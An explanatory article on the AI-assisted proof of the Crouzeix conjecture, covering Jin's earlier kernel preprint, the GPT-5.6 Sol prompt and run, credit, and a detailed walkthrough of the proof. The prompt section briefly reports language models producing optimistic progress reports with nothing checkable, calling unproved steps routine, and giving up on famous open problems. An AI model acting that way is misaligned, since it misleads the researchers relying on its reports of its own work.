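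The argument works only if the whole numerical range W(A) lies behind the line. If Ω contains the eigenvalues of A but not all of W(A), the kernel can have a negative eigenvalue.

### What the kernel did in earlier proofs

Malman and colleagues call the operator behind this kernel an essential tool in all the main proofs of a finite constant, from the Delyons' proof to Crouzeix and Palencia's.

It came from a much older problem: finding a harmonic function, such as a steady temperature, inside a region from its values on the boundary. The classical method gives each boundary point σ the weight (1/π) Re(n(σ)/(σ − z)), which depends on the interior point z. Multiplied by the length of a short piece of boundary, this weight is the angle the piece takes up when viewed from z, divided by π. The angles around z add up to 2π, so the weights add up to 2. Integrating the boundary values against these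 weights gives a double-layer potential.

Replacing z with the matrix A turns each weight into the matrix P(σ) and the total into 2I. This explains the 2 in Crouzeix and Palencia's argument. Their matrix S = f(A) + g(A)* is the integral of f(σ)P(σ) along the boundary. Since |f| is at most 1 and every P(σ) is positive, the norm of S is at most that of the total, which is 2. Without positivity, large contributions could cancel in the total but reinforce each other in S, and the bound would fail.

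Malman and colleagues used the same weights to find out how much the region's shape affects the constant. They defined a number a, at least 0 and less than 1, that measures how much the correction g can vary over the region, and proved that the constant 1 + √(1 + a) works. For a disk, a is 0 and the constant is 2. For an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, their estimate gives about 2.19. But some thin quadrilaterals have a arbitrarily close to 1, so the method gives no constant smaller than 1 + √2 that works for all shapes.

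### What happens as the region shrinks

Jin asked what happens to the kernel as Ω shrinks towards W(A). Programs that compute functions of a matrix by integrating along a boundary often use a smooth region slightly larger than W(A). If P(σ) has an eigenvalue close to zero, its inverse is very large, and these computations can become inaccurate.

In his main theorem, boundary points approach a point σ₀ on the edge of W(A) as the regions shrink. If σ₀ is not an eigenvalue of A, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at these points goes to zero. The tangent line at σ₀ touches W(A), so the distance Re(n̄(σ₀ − y*Ay)) is zero for some y of length 1. By the identity above, the kernel at σ₀ sends the vector (σ₀I − A)y to zero. The kernels at nearby boundary points are close to this one, so each has an eigenvalue close to zero.

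So no positive lower bound on the eigenvalues can hold for all the regions, unless A is a multiple of the identity. In that case W(A) is a single point, which is an eigenvalue.

The rate depends on the gap δ between the tangent line of Ω at σ and the parallel line that touches W(A). Jin proves that the smallest eigenvalue lies between δ/‖B‖² and δ‖B⁻¹‖². He also derives narrower bounds for the case where the largest eigenvalue of Re(n̄A) is separate from the others.

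His fully worked example is the matrix A = [0 1; 0 0], which attains Crouzeix's constant. Its numerical range W(A) is a disk of radius 1/2. For a disk of slightly larger radius r, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is exactly (r − 1/2)/r². At r = 0.51 this is 0.0384. The general bounds place it between 0.0068 and 0.218, and the narrower ones between 0.0378 and 0.0400. At r = 0.4 the disk still contains the matrix's only eigenvalue, 0, but no longer contains W(A), and the formula gives −0.625.

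### Three scales at an eigenvalue

The theorem does not cover points σ₀ that are eigenvalues of A, because (σI − A)⁻¹ grows without limit as σ approaches them. For these points Jin considered σ = σ₀ + εn, a distance ε straight out from the edge. As ε approaches zero, some eigenvalues of the kernel grow as 1/ε, others may shrink in proportion to ε, and the rest do not approach zero.

All three kinds occur for A = diag(0, i, 1), the diagonal matrix with these entries. Its numerical range is the triangle with corners 0, i and 1. Take σ = −ε, just to the left of the corner at 0, with n = −1. The preprint's formula for normal matrices gives one eigenvalue of the kernel for each eigenvalue λ of A, namely Re(n/(σ − λ)):

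| ε | λ = 0: 1/ε | λ = i: ε/(1 + ε²) | λ = 1: 1/(1 + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The first eigenvalue grows because σ is approaching 0. The second shrinks because i lies on the same vertical edge of the triangle as 0, so the tangent line also approaches i. The point 1 stays well behind the line, and its eigenvalue barely changes. With the factor 1/π, the three values at ε = 0.01 are about 31.8, 0.0032 and 0.315.

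The limit of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue depends on the direction from which σ approaches the corner. If σ approaches the same corner along the diagonal, with n = −(1 + i)/√2, the tangent line meets the triangle only at 0, and the smallest eigenvalue tends to about 0.71 rather than zero.

Halfway along the vertical edge, at σ = i/2 − ε, A has no eigenvalue nearby and nothing grows. For ε = 0.01, the kernel has one eigenvalue of 0.795 and two of 0.040, which come from the ends of the edge. Jin proposes counting small eigenvalues as a "face detector", since a flat edge of W(A) always produces at least two of them.

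The preprint mistakenly lists as open the case where σ₀ is a defective eigenvalue, one with too few eigenvectors, and suggests that the kernel may then grow faster than 1/ε. An eigenvalue on the edge of W(A) can't be defective. This follows from the preprint's own proof, which shows that if Av = σ₀v at such a point, then A*v = σ̄₀v. If σ₀ were defective, there would be a vector w with (A − σ₀I)w = v for some eigenvector v. Multiplying on the left by v* would make the left side zero and the right side ‖v‖², which is not zero. The mistake doesn't affect the theorems, but a specialist referee would probably have caught it.

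### The numerical experiments

Jin checked his formulas with Python programs. In one experiment he generated a random 5×5 matrix with complex entries, fixed a direction and moved σ towards the edge of W(A), from a distance of about a tenth to about a millionth. The smallest eigenvalue shrank in proportion to the distance, as predicted. Its eigenvector turned towards the predicted direction, with an error that shrank at the same rate.

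He then varied the direction and compared the rate of shrinking with his formula at a distance of 0.00001. The rate differed several-fold between directions, but the formula matched it to roughly one part in ten thousand. He tested eigenvalues on the edge with three small non-normal matrices. One of them, a 5×5 matrix, was expected to have two shrinking eigenvalues, close to ε/4 and ε, and the program found both.

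Since Jin had already proved the formulas, the experiments mainly check for algebra mistakes. They do not test the conjecture, because none of them compares ‖p(A)‖ with the maximum of |p| on W(A).

In the plots, the rate of shrinking has sharp peaks near directions where the edge is almost flat, which led him to ask whether the rate could serve as an easily computed measure of the edge's curvature. Any such relation would have to involve the square of the curvature, because doubling A doubles the size of W(A), which halves the curvature, but divides the rate by four.

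### How the preprint relates to the conjecture

Jin presents the conjecture as background, citing Crouzeix's 2004 and 2007 papers, the proof of the constant 1 + √2, and a 2025 paper by Schwenninger and de Vries on the double-layer potential. He does not try to prove the conjecture or lower the constant.

His theorems would not have lowered the bound of 1 + √2 either. Crouzeix and Palencia's bound on S requires only that the kernel be positive and have total 2I, and both properties hold however close Ω is to W(A). An eigenvalue near zero can make a computation inaccurate, but it does not weaken the 1 + √2 bound.

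The preprint shows that Jin had found the field's central tool months before the proof. Ryan O'Loughlin, a mathematician at the University of Reading and a co-author of Malman's paper, told China Newsweek that the July proof still builds on the 2017 work, in which this kernel is essential.

The paper's mathematics goes beyond a basic linear algebra course, but it mostly applies standard results from graduate textbooks, such as Weyl's inequality, which bounds how much eigenvalues change when a matrix changes slightly. A capable reader could learn these without a mathematics degree. The paper does not mention ultrasound, and its test matrices are random or chosen by hand, so it does not help identify the problem that first led Jin to the subject.

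The preprint also contains no statement about AI use, so Jin may have written it alone or with a language model's help. Any such help came from an earlier model than GPT-5.6 Sol, the one behind the Crouzeix proof, which only became available on 9 July. The preprint shows that he was pursuing questions in this area by February, but it is evidence of a solid command of the kernel only if he worked out the proofs himself.

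### The picture of an outsider

Much of the press coverage presents Jin as a stranger to mathematics. 新智元's article on 网易 calls him an outsider with a scalpel and says his background has nothing to do with the subject. It says he noticed the conjecture, liked it and decided to try it with a language model instead of pen and paper. 凤凰网 likewise describes his academic background as far from mathematics. Neither its report nor the article from Washington University in St. Louis mentions the February preprint.

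These descriptions are fair about his degrees but misleading about his preparation, because he had spent at least five months working on or around the conjecture and had already posted a long paper on the kernel behind the best known bound. The mistake about defective eigenvalues suggests that he was not yet a specialist. Crouzeix told China Newsweek that the breakthrough was mainly due to AI, but he also stressed that Jin understood the conjecture, which seems plausible given the February paper.

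## The prompt and the sixteen-hour run of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026, and Jin posted his proof on 27 July. Unless he was among the few people who had the model earlier, he prepared the prompt, ran the model and wrote the first version of the paper within 18 days.

### The model and the Work mode

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents Sol as the most capable of three new models, above the cheaper Terra and Luna. Jin used Sol in ChatGPT's Work mode, which is for long tasks rather than conversation. There, it carries out many steps by itself and returns a finished product, usually something like a report or a spreadsheet.

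Users can choose how much effort the model puts in. The "max" setting gives it more time to try alternatives and check its work. The "ultra" setting runs several agents at once, four by default, each a copy of the model working on its own part of the task. Jin asked for many agents in his prompt, which suggests he used ultra, but the news reports do not include his setting.

Sol was better at mathematics than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 72.5%. Townsend had been giving the Crouzeix conjecture to ChatGPT for a year, according to China Newsweek's article on 网易. Sometimes it produced an argument that looked complete but contained an error, and sometimes it got stuck at a key step. He suspects that Sol crossed a threshold in mathematical ability.

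A second proof supports him. Lorist and Schwenninger used Sol Pro, a higher-quality option, on 25 and 26 July and also arrived at a proof, before learning of Jin's work on 28 July. They had the model re-examine the 2017 proof of the bound 1 + √2 and look for improvements, rather than leaving it to search for hours. Two successes within weeks of the release, with such different instructions, suggest that the new model mattered more than the wording of any prompt.

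### OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture

Jin adapted his prompt from one that OpenAI had used on the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. The conjecture states that every finite graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that uses each edge exactly twice. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would cut a connected part of the graph in two. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are cycles, and every edge belongs to exactly two of them.

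OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* notes that several mathematicians posed the problem independently. OpenAI announced its proof when it released the model, and also published the prompt. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Noga Alon of Princeton University said the proof was surprisingly short. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects more such cases, because a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from working on it.

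The full text of the prompt is in OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. The prompt defines the problem, lists the partial results that do not count, and explains at length how up to 64 agents should share the work. Sutherland described most of it as scaffolding to get the model to put in the necessary effort. One instruction is to work for at least eight hours before considering whether to stop. But the successful run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so the model did not follow every instruction literally.

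Much of this text would work for any open problem, but the definitions, the list of insufficient results and the list of typical errors are specific to one problem. For example, OpenAI excluded proofs for special classes of graphs. The equivalent insufficient result for the Crouzeix conjecture would be a proof for 3×3 matrices, or a proof for all matrices with a constant of 2.3.

### How Jin organised the search

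Brett Wick, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, compared Jin's prompt to the organisation of a research group. Jin asked for a varied set of approaches, sorted into "approach families". This guards against a model's tendency to keep developing the first plausible idea long after it has stopped being useful. OpenAI sorts the families by mathematical idea rather than wording, because different agents can describe the same idea differently.

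Jin also told the model not to let one attractive method dominate the search. In OpenAI's version, most agents do not learn in the early rounds which approach is the favourite, and some have to switch if too many choose the same one. Without such a rule, the agents may all reach the same dead end. Human researchers have a similar problem. O'Loughlin told China Newsweek that after 2017 many of them concentrated on getting a smaller constant from the existing method. The July proof still uses that method's tools, so the search needed to find a new way of using them.

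Another rule required the model to abandon any reduction that merely replaced the conjecture with an equally difficult unproved lemma. For instance, proving the Crouzeix conjecture for n × n matrices with n different eigenvalues is enough, because every other matrix has such matrices arbitrarily close to it. An agent could mistake this reduction for major progress, although the remaining case is as hard as the whole conjecture. Jin's final proof uses the reduction but also contains a new argument for the remaining case. OpenAI's wording allows this, since a blocked route can reopen when someone proposes a new mechanism.

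Other agents had to attack each candidate proof, looking for gaps, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions and false intermediate claims. One easy mistake is to swap A and A* in a product, which is valid in general only for normal matrices, where the conjecture is trivial. Another would be to assume that the quantity m in Lorist and Schwenninger's bound is never negative, which is true for 2×2 matrices but not for some larger ones. However, the checking agents run on the same model as the agents that write the proofs, so they may overlook the same errors.

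Jin required agents to return lemmas, equations, constructions or counterexamples instead of reporting that an approach looked promising. A model can produce optimistic reports indefinitely, and they contain nothing the coordinating agent can check. OpenAI's prompt also disallows calling an important unproved step "routine".

If a round failed, the model had to start another, which guards against stopping early and reporting the problem as open. It could return to an abandoned approach only with a new idea. This makes it less likely to repeat the same failures for hours.

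Jin was stricter about outside information than OpenAI, which allowed web searches for ordinary background but not for a solution. According to China Newsweek, his task statement ruled out the web entirely, along with earlier chats, other projects and local files. This kept the model from looking up the conjecture, finding that it was open and giving up. If the model followed the restriction, it also did not take the key idea from a web page or Jin's own notes.

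凤凰网 goes too far when it writes that the model did purely original thinking while physically disconnected from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol runs on remote computers, and before Jin gave it the task it had been trained on an enormous amount of text, very probably including the main papers on the conjecture.

### Assuming that a proof exists

In the most debatable line, which is the same in both prompts, Jin told the model to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists". The line is meant to keep the model from simply saying that the problem is open, summarising the partial results and stopping. According to Scientific American, many mathematicians have seen models do this when they recognise a famous open problem.

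Wick objects that a conjecture may be false, or its proof may be far beyond the model's reach. If only a complete proof is acceptable, a persistent system may eventually accept an argument with a subtle gap. He would allow a proof, a counterexample, or a precisely described obstruction. For an obstruction, the model must rigorously identify the barrier that stops several independent approaches, rather than merely get stuck.

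Ransford and Schwenninger proved that Crouzeix and Palencia's lemma can't give a constant below 1 + √2. That result is close to what he has in mind, although it concerns only one approach.

OpenAI's prompt has inconsistent instructions about partial results. The first is to return the strongest rigorous partial result and its exact remaining gap if no complete proof survives checking. A few lines later, another instruction is not to return any partial result. According to China Newsweek, Jin's version allowed the task to end only with a complete proof that had passed the checks, so he kept the stricter rule.

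The assumption was reasonable for this problem. The proved cases and Overton's computer searches pointed to a constant of 2, so time spent looking for a counterexample would probably have been wasted. A false proof would have done limited damage as long as Jin and other mathematicians checked it before relying on it. But it could have taken up a lot of their time, and many other conjectures have much less evidence behind them, so Wick's three outcomes are safer as a general rule.

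Jin's success does not show that the line was necessary, because nobody has reported what the same prompt does without it. To find out, Wick proposes running four versions of the prompt on a real research problem: the original, one without the assumption, one in which an expert has chosen the families of approaches, and one that devotes much of the effort to finding counterexamples. He would count new lemmas and reformulations as well as complete proofs.

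OpenAI compared Sol with and without the ultra setting, which uses several agents, on three tests of web research, command-line work and computer security. Ultra raised the scores by 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points. None of the tests involved mathematical proofs, where pursuing several approaches for hours may matter more.

### The sixteen hours

Jin started the run and did not intervene until it ended, about sixteen hours later. Townsend told China Newsweek that, according to Jin, the run that finally gave the proof took that long. Townsend said he does not know what happened during it.

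That description does not make clear whether Jin had tried before. Neither Townsend's interview nor Jin's paper mentions a failed run. The number of attempts matters for judging the method, because a success on the first try would be much more impressive than one on the twentieth.

Jin's sixteen-hour run may have used a similar amount of computation to OpenAI's run on the cycle double cover conjecture, which took about an hour. If all 64 of OpenAI's agents worked the whole time, they did almost 64 hours of work in total, about as much as four agents would do in sixteen hours. The number of agents in Jin's run has not been publicly established.

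新智元's article on 网易 on 13 August said the model went through tens of thousands of hypotheses, refutations and reconstructions, and 凤凰网 repeated the claim a day later in nearly the same words. Neither gives a source. Twenty thousand such cycles in sixteen hours would mean one about every three seconds, which is possible for many agents working in parallel, but the claim is more likely an embellishment.

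The run's most important result was a choice of points at which to evaluate a matrix-valued function so that the correction left over in earlier proofs cancels. Wick reports that Townsend and Greenbaum describe this choice as the decisive part of the argument.

### From the run to the paper

Jin released four versions of the paper between 27 July and 7 August. In the first, he said that ChatGPT had proposed a key step, but he explained it only briefly. Townsend first asked why nobody had proved the conjecture in all those years if this was true, and he needed several hours of calculation to convince himself that it worked.

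The 7 August version of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* (2026) proves the conjecture as part of a more general theorem, with applications to rings, ellipses and other regions. Jin thanks Elijah Winners for simplifying the central proof, so the published argument is not exactly what the run produced. The paper has 45 references, whereas the mathematician Thomas Bloom criticised the lack of citations in OpenAI's cycle double cover proof, according to The Decoder.

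Jin explains ChatGPT's role in the "Data Availability Statement" near the end of the paper. He credits ChatGPT with choosing the points, including an extra point at zero that makes the correction cancel. It also helped with the exposition, bibliography and typesetting. Jin takes full responsibility for the mathematics and the citations.

This statement is precise about the key idea but less so about the rest of the proof. The model may have produced the whole proof, since Jin had asked it for a complete one and Townsend speaks of the run that gave "the proof". Read alone, the statement could also mean that the model supplied one idea and Jin worked out everything around it. Jin describes the double-layer calculus used elsewhere in the proof as classical, and his February preprint was about the kernel behind it.

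On GitHub, a site for sharing files, he also posted the prompt, successive drafts and a chat log with private information removed. Wick calls this unusually transparent and suggests, as a provisional standard, that other researchers name the model and mode, publish the prompt or its substance, and say which steps a person has checked independently. The paper's own statement names only ChatGPT, so readers have to look in the other material for the model, the mode and who checked which steps.

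### Who can afford such a run

Wick worries that access to the strongest models will become a source of inequality in mathematics. Traditionally, a pure mathematician at a small institution needed little more than a library to work on the same theorem as one at a leading university. A rich group that runs parallel searches for weeks would have an advantage that a student with a few hours of ordinary chat couldn't match. Wick would address access before the other institutional problems he discusses, because it determines who gets results.

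Under OpenAI's terms in July, free users could use only Terra in Work mode, while subscribers to the Plus plan and above could choose Sol with the max setting. The ultra setting in Work mode required a Pro or Enterprise plan.

Programmers who paid by use paid $30 per million tokens, or word fragments, that Sol wrote. If an agent wrote 50 tokens a second for sixteen hours, its output would cost about $86. The output of four such agents would cost about $350, and that of 64 about $5,500, not counting the charge for the text they read.

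Jin's case is somewhat reassuring, because he worked in a hospital and used a commercial product. Many researchers may be able to do a single run like his. The inequality Wick describes would come mainly from the number of runs, since a group that can afford a hundred has many more chances to succeed.

### Dividing the credit

Opinions on who proved the conjecture vary widely. *Crouzeix-Conjecture has fallen*, a hostile blog post on Quantum Calculus, credits a machine and laments what AI is doing to beautiful problems. Weisstein writes that Jin gave the proof and that GPT-5.6 Sol generated the key argument. Weisstein's account fits the evidence better and is close to the view of Crouzeix, who gives most of the credit to AI but stresses that Jin understood the problem.

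Jin's clearest contributions were choosing the problem and adapting the prompt before the run, then turning the result into a paper that specialists could check. Adapting the prompt took judgement, but most of the search strategy was OpenAI's. That strategy may have mattered more to Jin than it would have to a specialist. Lorist and Schwenninger knew which proof to examine and could guide the model themselves, whereas Jin relied on the prompt to guide it.

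The problem was also a good choice. Wick thinks a long automated search works best when the goal is precise, the problem has several different formulations, false intermediate claims are easy to detect, and the existing theory is almost sufficient. The Crouzeix conjecture has all these features, and an agent can test many claims about it on small matrices. But Jin was already interested in the conjecture months before this model existed, because he liked its statement. He may have recognised in July that it suited a long automated search, or he may have been lucky.

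Earlier mathematicians deserve much of the credit. O'Loughlin compared the proof to a ten-piece puzzle in which earlier researchers had placed nine pieces and AI added the tenth. Schwenninger used the same comparison for his own proof with Lorist. He told ter Denge that nobody solves such a problem alone and named Crouzeix and the doctoral candidate Jens de Vries among those who had supplied important parts.

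Luo Qinyu, a ByteDance scientist who posted a third paper on the conjecture on 25 August, was more explicit than Jin about how he and GPT-5.6 Sol divided the work. According to China Newsweek, he wrote that the model had helped to propose, refine and check both of his proofs, including several key ideas, and that he had set the direction, decided which arguments to use and checked the mathematics.

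## How Jin's proof works

Jin's proof adds up the powers of a matrix T = f(A), with shrinking weights, and shows that the total cannot exceed a fixed size. The bound ‖T‖ ≤ 2 then follows from the first two terms. Most steps use tools specialists already had. The exception is a choice of points at which to evaluate a matrix-valued function, the idea Jin credits to ChatGPT.

### A smooth region and a convenient matrix

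The positive boundary kernel P(σ) that Jin studied in February requires a convex region Ω with a smooth boundary and W(A) inside it. W(A) may have corners, so *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* takes Ω to be all points within a small distance of W(A), which rounds off the corners and keeps the region convex. If W(A) is the segment from −1 to 1, for example, Ω has the shape of a running track.

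Jin also replaces A with a nearby matrix B that has n different eigenvalues β₁, …, βₙ. Every point of W(B) lies within ‖B − A‖ of W(A), so W(B) fits inside Ω if B is close enough to A. The goal is now to show that T = f(B) has norm at most 2 if f is analytic on and around Ω and |f| ≤ 1 there.

The last step of the proof takes two limits. First B approaches A while Ω stays fixed, and then Ω shrinks to W(A). The bound still holds after both limits because the constant 2 doesn't depend on B or Ω. The older bound ‖X‖·‖X⁻¹‖, where the columns of X are eigenvectors of B, would grow without limit as B approaches A if A has too few eigenvectors to form a basis.

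### An average with a correction

The kernel P turns a function h on the boundary of Ω into a matrix Φ(h), which is half the integral of h(σ)P(σ) along the boundary. The kernel is positive and integrates to 2I, so Φ(1) = I and Φ(h) is a weighted average of the values of h, with matrices as weights. If h has a positive real part everywhere, so does Φ(h), meaning that the eigenvalues of (Φ(h) + Φ(h)*)/2 are positive.

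For an analytic function h, Crouzeix and Palencia's identity is

2Φ(h) = h(B) + g(B)*,

where g is an analytic function made from the complex conjugate of h. Positivity controls the left side. The conjecture concerns only the first term on the right, so the proof has to separate it from the correction g(B)*.

Crouzeix and Palencia took h = f. Jin uses a whole family of functions, one for each complex number w with |w| < 1:

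h = (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) = 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + 2w³f³ + …

The real part of h is (1 − |wf|²)/|1 − wf|², which is positive because |wf| < 1. So the matrix H(w) = Φ(h) has a positive real part at every point w of the unit disk. The identity gives

H(w) = (I − wT)⁻¹ + E(w),

where E(w) comes from the correction. The first term equals I + wT + w²T² + …, so H contains every power of T.

If E(w) were zero for every w, the proof would be almost finished. The matrix (I − wT)⁻¹ would have positive real part, and so would I − wT, because inverting a matrix preserves this property. For every vector x of length 1, the real part of w·x*Tx would then be less than 1 whenever |w| < 1, so |x*Tx| would be at most 1. The norm of T is at most twice the largest value of |x*Tx|, so ‖T‖ would be at most 2. This shortcut works when Ω is a disk and f is zero at its centre. For other regions, E(w) is usually not zero.

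### The form of the correction

The proof does not need to know how large E(w) is, only what form it has. E(w) is the conjugate transpose of a function of B, so the eigenvectors of B simplify it. In terms of X, the matrix T is XΛX⁻¹, where Λ is diagonal with entries λᵢ = f(βᵢ). Multiplying H(w) by X* on the left and by X on the right gives

X*H(w)X = G(I − wΛ)⁻¹ + Ψ(w)G, with G = X*X.

The matrix G is the Gramian of the eigenvectors of B, which means its entries are their inner products. For B = [1/2 1; 0 −1/2], the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and G = [1 1; 1 2].

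The matrix Ψ(w) is diagonal, with unknown entries ψ₁(w), …, ψₙ(w). The function ψᵢ appears only in row i of Ψ(w)G. All the ψᵢ are zero at w = 0, because H(0) = I.

### Choosing the points

A positive real part also restricts how the values of H at different points relate to each other. The standard way to express this is with a function of two points:

K(w, z) = (H(w) + H(z)*)/(1 − w z̄).

This is a positive kernel: for any finite list of points wᵢ and vectors ξᵢ, the sum of ξᵢ*K(wᵢ, wⱼ)ξⱼ over all pairs i, j is at least zero. (The positivity of P(σ), which depends on only one point, is a simpler property.)

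The simplest case shows why such sums cannot be negative. If H equals 1 everywhere, K is 2/(1 − w z̄), which expands into 2(1 + w z̄ + w²z̄² + …). Each power adds twice the squared absolute value of a single number to the sum.

The inequality holds for every choice of points and vectors, so the problem is to choose them in such a way that the unknown functions ψᵢ disappear. Jin's proof uses n + 1 samples:

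- For each i, the point wᵢ = λ̄ᵢ/2, half the conjugate of an eigenvalue of T, with a vector that has an arbitrary number uᵢ in position i and zeros elsewhere.
- The point 0, with a vector v still to be chosen.

Every |λᵢ| is at most 1, so the points all lie within 1/2 of the centre of the disk. For the 2×2 matrix above, with f(z) = z, they are 1/4, −1/4 and 0.

The vector at wᵢ picks out row i, so ψᵢ affects the sum only through its value at that one point. In the sum, ψᵢ(wᵢ) is multiplied by ūᵢ and by

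Σⱼ Gᵢⱼuⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4) + (Gv)ᵢ.

There are n such factors, and v has n entries. Since G is invertible, exactly one v makes all the factors zero. The inequality then no longer depends on the unknown values.

The proof needs the sample at the origin. Without it, the term (Gv)ᵢ would be missing, and the factors could all be zero only if every uᵢ were zero, which would make the inequality trivial. The origin adds no unknowns, because every ψᵢ is zero there.

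### The inequality that remains

The conjugates in the sampling points make the remaining terms depend on the products λ̄ᵢλⱼ, which turn into sums of powers of T. Expanding 1/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4) as a geometric series shows that the matrix with entries Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4) equals X*RX, where

R = I + T*T/4 + (T²)*T²/16 + (T³)*T³/64 + …

For any vector x, the number x*Rx is ‖x‖² + ‖Tx‖²/4 + ‖T²x‖²/16 + …, the sum of the squared lengths of x and its images under the powers of T, with weights 1/4ᵏ. Replacing these weights with 1/2ᵏ gives x*Qx. Both series converge because no |λᵢ| exceeds 1. Jin describes the matrices X*RX and X*QX as weighted Gramians.

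For matrices, M ≥ 0 means that M has no negative eigenvalues, and M ≤ N means that N − M ≥ 0. In the coordinates of R and Q, the samples at the points wᵢ contribute 4Q − 2R to the inequality. The terms that link them to the origin contribute −(Q + I)R − R(Q + I), and the origin itself contributes 2R². Together they give

4(Q − R) − (Q − R)R − R(Q − R) ≥ 0.

Now let e be an eigenvector of R of length 1, with eigenvalue α. Multiplying by e* on the left and e on the right turns the matrix inequality into one between numbers:

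2(2 − α) · e*(Q − R)e ≥ 0.

The second factor is at least α − 1 because Q − R is at least R − I, which holds since the weight 1/2ᵏ is at least twice 1/4ᵏ for k ≥ 1. If α were greater than 2, the first factor would be negative and the second positive, which contradicts the inequality. So no eigenvalue of R exceeds 2, and R ≤ 2I.

### The last step and a test

Jin samples at half the conjugate eigenvalues. Åhag and colleagues generalised this part of the argument to the points τλ̄ᵢ, for any τ between 0 and 1. After the limits from B to A and from Ω to W(A), their estimate for T = f(A) is

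Σ τ²ᵏ (Tᵏ)*Tᵏ ≤ I/(1 − τ),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, … and |f| ≤ 1 on W(A). At τ = 1/2 this is Jin's R ≤ 2I.

No term in the sum has a negative eigenvalue, so the inequality remains true if one keeps only the terms k = 0 and k = 1:

I + τ²T*T ≤ I/(1 − τ).

Subtracting I leaves τ/(1 − τ) times I on the right. Dividing by τ² then gives

T*T ≤ I/(τ(1 − τ)).

The largest eigenvalue of T*T is ‖T‖², so ‖T‖² ≤ 1/(τ(1 − τ)). The product τ(1 − τ) is largest at τ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The bound is then ‖T‖² ≤ 4, or ‖T‖ ≤ 2, which is the Crouzeix conjecture.

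Other values of τ give bounds weaker than 2, but any τ between about 0.22 and 0.78 still gives a constant below 1 + √2, the bound from 2017.

One test of the estimate is the matrix A = [0 2; 0 0] with f(z) = z. Here T = A, and W(A) is the disk of radius 1, so |f| ≤ 1 on it. Since T² = 0, the sum stops after two terms. T*T is diagonal with entries 0 and 4, so the sum is diagonal with entries 1 and 1 + 4τ².

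| τ | Largest eigenvalue of the sum, 1 + 4τ² | Upper limit, 1/(1 − τ) | Resulting bound on ‖T‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.31 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 3.25 | 4 | 2.31 |

The two sides are equal only at τ = 1/2, because 1 − (1 − τ)(1 + 4τ²) = τ(1 − 2τ)². The norm of T is exactly 2, so the last step holds with equality for this matrix.

Replacing the entry 2 with a larger number c gives the sum at τ = 1/2 the eigenvalue 1 + c²/4, which is above the limit of 2. This does not contradict the theorem, because W(A) is then a disk of radius c/2, and |f| exceeds 1 somewhere in that disk.

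The terms that the last step discards also give information about T. Suppose that ‖Tx‖ = 2 for some vector x of length 1. The first two terms of x*Rx then add up to 2, so all the later ones must be zero, and T²x = 0. Åhag and colleagues go further and prove that if such an x exists, T contains the test matrix as a separate 2×2 block in suitable perpendicular coordinates.

### Infinite dimensions and other regions

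The theorem for finite matrices also covers any bounded operator A on an infinite-dimensional space. For a polynomial p of degree d and a vector x, p(A)x depends only on the vectors x, Ax, …, Aᵈx. Jin restricts A to the finite-dimensional space they span and projects the result back into that space. The resulting finite matrix has its numerical range inside W(A) and produces the same vector p(A)x.

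Jin states the central theorem for a kernel whose total is m times I, where m is at least 2. The sampling points are then λ̄ᵢ/m, and the conclusion is ‖T‖ ≤ m. The numerical range corresponds to the case m = 2.

This version does not require a convex region. For example, it applies to the ring between circles of radius 1/R and R when ‖A‖ and ‖A⁻¹‖ are both at most R. A suitable kernel again has total 2I, so the constant is 2, and Jin shows that no smaller constant works for all such matrices. For a disk with N separate round holes, under similar conditions on the matrix, the method gives a constant of N + 1. Jin leaves open whether this is the best possible constant.

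### Why earlier methods stopped at 1 + √2

Earlier proofs also started from the average Φ(f), but they used only the size of the correction. In 2007 Crouzeix showed that 2Φ(f) and f(A) differ by at most 9.08 in norm. Since 2Φ(f) has norm at most 2, this gives his constant 11.08. Crouzeix and Palencia's much better bound, |g| ≤ 1, lowered the constant to 1 + √2, which *Remarks on the Crouzeix-Palencia proof* identified as the best constant their lemma can give.

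Luo (2026) notes in *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* that an estimate for f(A) and its correction combined does not by itself give the sharp bound for f(A). A better constant required more information about how f(A) and the correction are related.

Some of that information comes from the higher powers of f. Lorist and Schwenninger, whose proof also uses all the powers together, show that the identity for f alone gives only the earlier bound of 1 + √2. In Jin's proof, the powers enter through H(w).

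The proof also uses the constant function 1. In *On the abstract approach to spectral constants*, Badea, O'Loughlin and Virtanen (2026) describe an abstract version of the problem that Raphaël Clouâtre, Maëva Ostermann and Thomas Ransford had studied. This version keeps the identity and the bounds but not the geometry of the numerical range. Its best constant is 1 + √2 if there is no condition on the function 1. In the example that attains this constant, the correction to 1 is −1.

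For the numerical range of a matrix, the correction to 1 is 1, because 2Φ(1) = 2I = I + I. So the example cannot come from a matrix and its numerical range. Jin's proof depends on this difference because it makes every ψᵢ zero at the origin, where the extra sample cancels the others.

Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford had conjectured that the constant drops to 2 in the abstract problem if the correction to 1 is 1. Jin proved this for finite matrices that can all be diagonalised in the same basis. Badea and colleagues then proved it in general, using the lemma from Lorist and Schwenninger's proof instead of Jin's sampling.

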